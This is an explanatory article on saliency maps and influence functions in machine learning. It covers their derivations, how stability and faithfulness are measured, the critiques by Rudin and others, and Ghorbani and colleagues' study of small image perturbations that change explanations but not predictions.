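# Saliency Maps and Influence Functions: Stability and Faithfulness to the Model

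## How saliency maps and influence functions explain a model

Saliency maps and influence functions explain a single prediction of a machine learning model. A saliency map gives each feature of the input (each pixel, if the input is an image) a score for how much it matters to the prediction. An influence function gives each training example a score for how much the prediction would change if that example had carried slightly more or less weight in training. Both are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are computed from a trained model and don't affect its training. Both have drawn criticism since 2017 because their scores can change when the prediction does not, and can be wrong about what the model would do if its input or training data were different.

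People use these methods when the model is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term to any function that is too complicated for a human to comprehend or that its owner keeps proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated. An engineer can read every parameter and still not know why the network labelled a scan malignant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, which can be useful without that understanding. Rudin objects to relying on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and recommends models simple enough to read directly. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would equal the model, so nobody would need the black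 box.

Explanations of a model can help doctors judge its predictions and engineers debug it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed saliency maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They suggested that specialists might use the maps to settle borderline grades and to decide how far to trust the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, worry that a doctor could also use the highlighted region to choose a biopsy site. As an example of debugging, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave several atoms of one molecule identical scores even though the atoms had different neighbours. They traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

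### The input gradient

Suppose a classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ on an input $x$ with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of that score with respect to the features:

$$w = \nabla_x S_c(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each entry $w_i$ measures how sensitive the score is to an infinitesimal change in feature $i$. If $w_i = 3$, raising feature $i$ by 0.01 and holding everything else fixed raises the score by about 0.03. The derivative may not accurately predict the effect of a large change, such as raising the feature by 10 or blanking it out.

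Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of a classifier's output probability as an explanation of one decision. The sign of an entry shows whether raising the feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. They wanted a more local explanation than the usual feature rankings, which cover a whole dataset. In their flower example, the classifier had to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other species. Petal size mattered for both, but in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking for the dataset would have hidden this difference in direction.

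Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. One backward pass through the network (the same procedure that computes gradients in training) gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. They then took absolute values and kept the largest across the three colour channels, leaving one non-negative number per pixel. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map shows where the score is sensitive but not in which direction.

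Their justification starts from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the weights plainly measure importance. The gradient of this model is $w$ at every input. Take $S = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$: the gradient is $(3, -2)$ at the point $(0,0)$ and still $(3,-2)$ at $(5,100)$, so every input gets the same saliency map, and the map predicts the effect of a change of any size exactly. A deep network is far from linear. Around a given image $x_0$ one can still approximate it by a linear function,

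$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0),$$

and the saliency map consists of the weights of that approximation. At another image the weights will generally differ.

### Baselines and averages

A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

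Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the model's output. In the example the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in output. This holds in general: the scores of all features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line comes within 5% of the integral. The choice of baseline matters, because the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, a black ball on a white background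 receives no score at all, however much the classifier depends on it.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, take a different route to the same end with a method called DeepLIFT. It also compares the input with a reference, but it works backwards through the network one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's difference from its reference value among the neurons that feed it. If $t$ is the output and $\Delta t$ its difference from the reference output, the contributions must satisfy

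$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

Dividing a contribution by $\Delta x_i$ gives a "multiplier", the counterpart of a derivative for a finite step. Multipliers follow a chain rule through the layers, as derivatives do. On the flat function above, DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 also assigns $x$ a score of 1. DeepLIFT needs a single backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds.

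SmoothGrad addresses a different defect. Raw gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person. They therefore averaged the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

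A noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best on their image network, and using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the map. They judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth to score them against. They also left open whether the speckle in the raw maps accurately reflects how the network decides.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. They are one of the training data attribution methods, which score training examples by their effect on a model's output. The technique comes from robust statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) credits it to work by Hampel in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

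The obvious way to measure what a training example contributed is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and seeing how the output changes. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples takes 50,000 extra training runs. An influence function replaces the deletion with a tiny change in the example's weight and uses calculus to estimate the effect without retraining.

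Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples, $\theta$ the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. The new optimum is

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

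$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. Writing $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian over the parameters, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, gives

$$H \,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

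That is how the parameters move. For the effect on the loss at a test example, the chain rule multiplies by the test gradient:

$$\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing an example from the training set amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-\frac1n \mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})$. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that a positive $\mathcal I$ means extra weight on the example raises the test loss, so the example is harmful to that prediction. A negative value means the example is helpful.

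The training gradient in this product is small for examples that the model already fits well, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to score high. The inverse Hessian then shortens the step where the average loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and lengthens it where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang tried leaving the inverse Hessian out of the calculation for a simple model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared helpful for recognising a test 7. When they included it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

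### The mean of four numbers

The smallest useful example has one parameter, $\theta$, and four data points, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss for a data point $z$ is half the squared error, $L(z,\theta) = \frac12 (z-\theta)^2$. The mean, $\hat\theta = 4$, minimises the average loss. The gradient of the loss for each data point is $\theta - z$, and the Hessian is 1.

For the example 10, the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$, so $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon = 6$. Removing it means setting $\epsilon = -\frac14$, which gives an estimated change of $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The actual mean of the remaining examples, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

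| Example removed | True mean afterwards | Influence estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The estimate is off because the influence function approximates the optimum's curve, $\hat\theta(\epsilon) = (4 + 10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, by its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$. For all four examples, the estimated change in the optimum is exactly three quarters of the true change, so the estimates rank the examples correctly. For a mean of $n$ numbers the fraction is $(n-1)/n$, so with 50,000 examples the error would be 0.002%.

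Errors grow when the quantity of interest is itself curved. Suppose the test value is 5, so that the test gradient is $4-5=-1$ and the influence of the 10 is $-(-1)(1)(-6) = -6$. The negative sign is correct, because the 10 lowers the test loss by pulling the mean up towards 5. But the formula predicts that removing the 10 will raise the test loss by 1.5, and the actual increase is 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. The formula still ranks the four examples correctly.

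A correct ranking of training examples by influence is enough for many purposes. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, which is a convex model, to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data of about 20,000 patients included 24 children, of whom 3 had returned. After they deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, the model misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children left in the training data had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest.

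### Assumptions, approximations and damping

The derivation needs the loss to have a unique minimum, so that "the new optimum" is well defined. It also needs training to have reached that minimum, because otherwise the gradient at the trained parameters is not zero, and it needs an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with a little regularisation meets all these conditions, but *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) stresses that deep networks generally do not. Grosse and colleagues explain that a large network has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, which leaves the Hessian singular, with directions of zero curvature. They add that engineers stop training early, at points where some curvatures may be negative.

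Along each principal direction of the Hessian, its inverse multiplies the step by one over the curvature $h$, which grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian and so changes the multiplier to $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a flat direction gets a multiplier of 100 instead of infinity. A direction with curvature 1 is hardly affected, so the estimated move in the example of the mean shrinks only from 1.5 to 1.485. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ on a network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. Basu and colleagues needed $\lambda = 0.001$ for a small network with a singular Hessian, trained on flower measurements.

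Damping alone is not enough if some curvature is more negative than $\lambda$ can offset. Many later implementations therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and, for the usual losses, never has negative curvature. With damping added, it is always invertible. With either change, the formula no longer describes quite the same training problem that produced the model.

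The remaining obstacle is the size of the Hessian. For $p$ parameters, building and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang solved for $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ without forming the Hessian, by repeatedly computing its product with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Once $s$ is known, scoring each training example takes only its gradient and a dot product. The method they favoured, LiSSA, samples a few training examples at each step and can need thousands of steps. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, which is far faster because it makes an additional approximation, treating the layers as independent and building each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.

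### Comparing two explanations

Checking whether an explanation has changed, or whether it matches the result of retraining, requires a measure of how similar two lists of scores are. Ghorbani and colleagues use two measures, both of which use the order of the scores and ignore their size.

Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, compares complete orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of item $i$ in two lists of $m$ items without ties,

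$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings, near 0 for unrelated ones, and $-1$ for reversed ones. The influence estimates for the mean have a rank correlation of 1 with the true values even though each estimate is 25% too small. Basu and colleagues prefer rank correlation for judging influence scores because, they argue, users mostly want the examples in the right order of importance.

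Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored items that two lists have in common. It suits a reader who looks only at the brightest parts of a map or the first few training examples, but it can disagree sharply with rank correlation. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels swap places, as a block, with the next 1,000, the top-1,000 overlap drops to zero, below the 2% that two random orderings would share on average, while the rank correlation is still 0.9999.

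## What it means for an explanation to be stable, and to be faithful

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same under a specified change that barely affects the prediction. It is faithful if it matches what the model does under a specified intervention, such as blanking out a pixel or retraining without one example. Both definitions depend on which change or intervention is chosen, so an explanation that passes for one choice may fail for another.

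### Measuring stability

The change may affect the input, as when a researcher adds faint noise to a photograph and recomputes its saliency map. It may affect the model, as when someone adjusts the parameters while keeping the predictions the same. Or it may affect the training run, as when engineers retrain the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed, which gives different parameters but usually about the same accuracy. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, warn that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input.

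An explanation method is not necessarily at fault if it explains two models differently, even when their outputs match. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that two networks with the same output on every input should always get the same explanation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) disagree in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, because different sorting algorithms produce the same list by different steps. Influence scores provide a simpler counterexample. A model that predicts the mean of its training data predicts 4 whether the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10 or 4, 4, 4 and 4. Removing the 10 from the first set lowers the prediction to 2, while removing a 4 from the second changes nothing.

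For changes to the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure based on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Write $\phi(x)$ for the explanation at $x$, a vector with one score per feature. Their measure is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, over all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$:

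$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

The measure has no set threshold for an acceptable value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes are not meaningful, they take the maximum over real test examples. When they searched for the worst case near a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found an image that looks almost identical. The network gives both images the same label, with probability 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the other, but their saliency maps are very different.

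The prediction stayed the same in that case, but the formula doesn't require this. Lyu and colleagues note that later work added this requirement. Without it, an explanation could score badly just because it changed along with the model's output.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and take the largest change itself, which they call max-sensitivity:

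$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|.$$

Max-sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the Lipschitz ratio over the same neighbourhood, but the two measures can differ greatly. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where two pieces meet. Inputs on either side of a border can be arbitrarily close, so the ratio has no upper limit, while max-sensitivity stays finite. Max-sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores, so Yeh and colleagues first rescale each explanation to length 1. They estimate the maximum from 50 random nearby inputs, so their estimate can be too low but never too high.

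### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces people. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons the model never used.

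Lyu and colleagues use two extreme examples to show how faithfulness differs from plausibility. A copy of every weight in the network would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody would find it convincing. If we instead asked users how they would decide and presented their answer as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible even though it revealed nothing about the model.

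Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

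A model may also base its answers on something no person would consider a good reason. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. A faithful explanation of those answers might give the question almost no weight, and a human judge would probably rate that explanation poorly.

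Defining faithfulness by the "reasoning process" is difficult because nobody can observe that process directly and compare it with the explanation. Researchers can check the results of interventions instead. Even then, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so assessing it requires a definite claim, which a list of scores does not provide by itself. A reader can take the scores as predictions of how the output changes with each feature, as a ranking of the features, or just as a selection of a few that matter. Tests based on these readings can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

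### Agreement and validity

Yeh and colleagues take the scores as predictions of change. Subtract a perturbation $I$ from the input $x$. The scores imply that the output $f$ will fall by $I^\top\phi(x)$, and running the model gives the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference over a chosen distribution of perturbations:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,f,x) = \mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x) - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

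A lower score is better, and which explanation scores lowest depends on the choice of perturbations. If each perturbation changes a single feature by an amount that shrinks to zero, the best explanation is the input gradient. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with a baseline, the best explanations are those whose predicted total matches the change in output. Integrated gradients has this property, which is called completeness.

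Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable. They define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and require two conditions. Agreement means that for each intervention the change $\hat\Delta$ predicted from the scores is close to the observed change $\Delta$:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi.$$

Validity means that the model's training covered inputs like the altered ones. Agreement within $\xi$ guarantees an infidelity of at most $\xi^2$ on the same interventions. Low infidelity does not guarantee close agreement on every intervention, because infidelity is an average and can be low even when one prediction is badly wrong.

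They argue that post-hoc saliency methods generally fail this standard. Gradients fail on agreement because they describe infinitesimal changes, while people usually want to know about large ones. Methods that blank out features fail on validity because the model never saw such inputs in training. The verdict on gradients seems too sweeping, since the definition leaves the family of interventions open, and a gradient agrees very well for small enough changes to a smooth model's input. The validity condition is odd because it concerns the model's training more than the explanation. A network still returns a score for a half-blanked image, and an explanation that predicts this score correctly is right about the model. The validity condition is meant to ensure that such a prediction is worth having.

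The same scheme applies to influence functions, with training examples in place of features. In the example of the mean, removing the 10 lowers the result by 2, and the estimate was 1.5, so the estimate is off by 0.5. Validity is less of a concern here, because a training set with one example missing is still an ordinary training set.

### One property without the other

A saliency map that highlights the centre of every image never changes, so its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. But it contains no information about the model, and it would be faithful only if the model were linear with weights equal to the map's values.

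An explanation can also be faithful but unstable. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because $x_1$ alone sets the maximum. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is the same but the gradient is (0, 1). The input has moved by 0.014 and the explanation by 1.41, which is 100 times as far. Points just across the border $x_1=x_2$ are even closer, and they bring the Lipschitz ratio at (1.00, 0.99) to 200. Yet both gradients are correct. At (1.00, 0.99), a slight rise in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, and a slight rise in $x_2$ does nothing. At (0.99, 1.00), the roles are reversed. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about the effect of small changes at one or both inputs.

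Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers rely on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, an explanation that differs between such inputs must be unfaithful. The max function is a counterexample, and some real classifiers may be too. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a network could recognise a cat by its body shape in one photograph and by its ears in another where the fur is slightly longer. Ju and colleagues add that a shared label is weak evidence of shared reasoning, since a two-class model that reasoned at random would give two inputs the same label half the time.

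Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves doubt that every use of an explanation calls for stability. Someone debugging a model probably wants to trace every influence on its output, including an erratic dependence on background noise, while a person hoping to learn about the world from the model should want the features it uses consistently.

The gradient of the max function is much less accurate for large changes. The table compares it with Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over every order in which the features can switch from a baseline (here zero) to their actual values. If $x_1$ switches first, it adds 1.00 and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ switches first, it adds 0.99 and $x_1$ adds the last 0.01. The averages are 0.505 for $x_1$ and 0.495 for $x_2$.

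| Change to the input (1.00, 0.99) | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted from the gradient | Fall predicted from Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower $x_1$ by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| Set $x_2$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Set both to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over the three changes that set features to zero, the infidelity is 0.33 for the gradient and 0.16 for the Shapley values. The Shapley values are also stable, since at (0.99, 1.00) they only change to 0.495 and 0.505. But for the small change, the Shapley values are wrong by half, while the gradient is exact.

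Yeh and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the gradient's instability to its large errors. Let $A$ be the most that the predicted effect $I^\top\phi$ changes, on average, as the input moves within a radius $r$. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the most that the model's output changes over the same moves, starting from $x$ and from $x-I$. Then somewhere within the radius the infidelity is at least

$$\left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2$$

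whenever $A$ exceeds $B+B'$. Take the intervention that subtracts 1 from $x_1$, and a radius just long enough to reach from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). Here $A$ is 1 and neither $B$ nor $B'$ is more than 0.0142, so the infidelity must reach at least 0.24 somewhere. At (1.00, 0.99) it is in fact 0.98. For the intervention that lowers $x_1$ by 0.005, $A$ is smaller than $B$ and the theorem implies nothing.

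Stability and faithfulness are independent only as long as the interventions are unspecified. If an explanation changes sharply while the model's output barely changes, it cannot be accurate everywhere about large interventions, though it can be exact about small ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) places the real tension between faithfulness at a point and faithfulness averaged over a neighbourhood, which fits this example.

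### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. Based on this definition, she argues that a perfect explanation would replace the black box, so an explanation that people use alongside the black box must be wrong somewhere.

The definition suits surrogates, which are simple models fitted to the outputs of a complex one. LIME, for example, fits a surrogate to a classifier's outputs around one input. Rudin's argument is sound for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole black box, though she notes that two models can produce the same outputs through different computations. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race correlates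 with age and criminal history, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce predictions that the black box had derived from those two.

An input gradient does not fit the definition, because all its entries can be exactly right without the gradient being a copy of the model. For example, the gradient (1, 0) is exact at (1.00, 0.99) but contains no information about the output at (3, 7). Leave-one-out retraining likewise shows exactly what happens without one example, at least for a model whose training has only one possible outcome. Shanklin and colleagues' point that scores come with no fixed claim is useful here, because whether an explanation is wrong depends on the question it is supposed to answer, and that question can be narrow.

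Jacovi and Goldberg make a version of this argument without mentioning surrogates. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that, by the pigeonhole principle, it must deviate from that reasoning on some inputs. But an explanation can lose information without being false. For example, "Raising $x_1$ slightly would raise the score" leaves out nearly everything about a network and can still be true. This objection does not undermine their practical conclusion that researchers should stop looking for single counterexamples and measure how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs.

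Rudin's better objection to narrow explanations is that they may leave out what the user needs. She shows saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, computed for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. The maps indicate which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. She also points out that if a surrogate is wrong 10% of the time and users can't tell when, they have little reason to trust it in any case. She suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". Similarly, a doctor might take a bright region in a gradient map to show the effect of a large change, such as whether the diagnosis would stand if that tissue were healthy.

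### Instability and surrogates

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, also attributes instability to approximating a complex function with a simpler surrogate. On this view, better methods could not correct it. The argument holds only if post-hoc explanations are surrogates and simplifying a function makes its explanation unstable.

Gradients are again an exception, because computing one involves differentiating the model itself rather than fitting a surrogate. Leonelli could reply that a gradient gives the slopes of a local linear approximation, as Simonyan and colleagues described it, and so is a surrogate for the model in a vanishingly small neighbourhood. Even so, the approximation does not cause the instability. In the max example, the slopes are exact at both points and differ because the function bends sharply between them.

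The other premise is weaker. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio is bounded for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the width $\sigma$ of the noise. Wider noise therefore gives a coarser but more stable summary of the model. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged gradient of the max function is (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.99, 1.00), and the largest Lipschitz ratio falls from 200 to less than 6. The extreme case is a constant map, which is perfectly stable because it gives the same explanation for every input.

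Surrogates can be unstable in practice. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, less stable than gradient-based methods. They attribute this partly to LIME's design, which scores a few large patches of an image rather than individual pixels. That kind of limitation can be corrected, but Leonelli is still right that when the model itself varies between neighbouring inputs, any method must trade detail at one input against consistency across its neighbours.

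### From the model to the phenomenon

Scientists often want an explanation of a model because they hope to learn about what it models. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not be enough for this. Researchers establish reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison checks whether the model reaches its predictions the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

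A saliency map can be faithful to a model without showing what causes the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a network accurately predicts storms from photographs of a weather station, and a faithful saliency map highlights the barometer. The network does rely on the barometer's needle, but moving the needle by hand would not cause a storm. Neither more accurate predictions in ordinary weather nor a sharper map would reveal this.

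Oh and Jin accept that accurate prediction can be enough for forecasting. Their criticism concerns claims about causes and mechanisms. Here they allow that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, provided it also has support from outside the model, such as established theory, evidence from systems whose workings are already known, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

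## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

With the max function, a tiny change to an input can overturn the explanation while the output stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether this also happens to saliency maps and influence functions when trained networks classify real photographs. Their study appeared at a workshop in 2017 and in full in 2019. It adapts the idea of adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. Here the attacker tries to change the explanation while keeping the label the same.

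### Searching for the worst perturbation

Let $\phi(x)$ be the explanation of an image $x$, and let $\delta$ be the change to its pixels. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x).$$

$D$ measures how different two explanations are, for example by counting how many of the first explanation's top $k$ pixels are missing from the second's. The bound $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a bound of 8 allows changes of up to about 3% of the range, which are hard to see.

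A count of pixels changes in jumps, so an attacker can't follow its gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced it with three smoother quantities, which give three attacks:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest at the start.
- The mass-center attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by score, as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker chooses.

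Each attack takes 300 small steps. At every step, it shifts each pixel value in the direction that increases the chosen quantity, then reduces any change that exceeds the bound to the bound. Of the images that kept the original label, it returns the one whose explanation changed most.

In a ReLU network, the input gradient is constant within each linear piece, so the derivative of a gradient map is zero and can't guide the search. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network that replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. The images they found also altered the original network's explanations without changing its predictions.

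### Saliency maps under noise and attack

The main experiment used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Ghorbani and colleagues computed three kinds of saliency map for SqueezeNet, a small network that classified all 512 correctly: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. As a baseline, they shifted every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.

After random shifts of size 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Two random orderings would share about 2%, so the maps still overlapped more than they would by chance, but anyone who read meaning into individual pixels would have been misled. The overall shape of the maps barely changed, and their centre of mass moved little. Ghorbani and colleagues found that movement of the centre of mass matched what people saw better than top-k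 overlap or rank correlation did.

The top-k and mass-center attacks were about equally effective by rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap, and both were far more effective than noise. The mass-center attack produced the most visible changes. Ghorbani and colleagues reported large changes even with a perturbation bound of 2. Integrated gradients was the most robust method, though the attacks still worked on it. One likely reason is that it adds up slopes along a whole path, so a perturbation has to alter many of them at once.

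The targeted attack has no average result because each photograph needs its own target region. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck, and a perturbation of size 8 moved the bright part of all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

Saliency maps for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, were harder to change. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to each image having fewer inputs. However, they also used a different network for these images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

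### Influence scores on a perturbed image

To test influence functions, Ghorbani and colleagues took an Inception network pretrained on ImageNet, froze all but the last layer, and trained that layer on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. They then perturbed 200 test images and recomputed the influence of every training image, keeping the training set and the parameters fixed.

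The attack on influence functions needs only one step. In the influence formula, the factor $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ depends on the training example but not on the test image, so the attacker can compute it once. The attacker then differentiates the remaining factor with respect to the test pixels and shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the influence of the three most influential training images.

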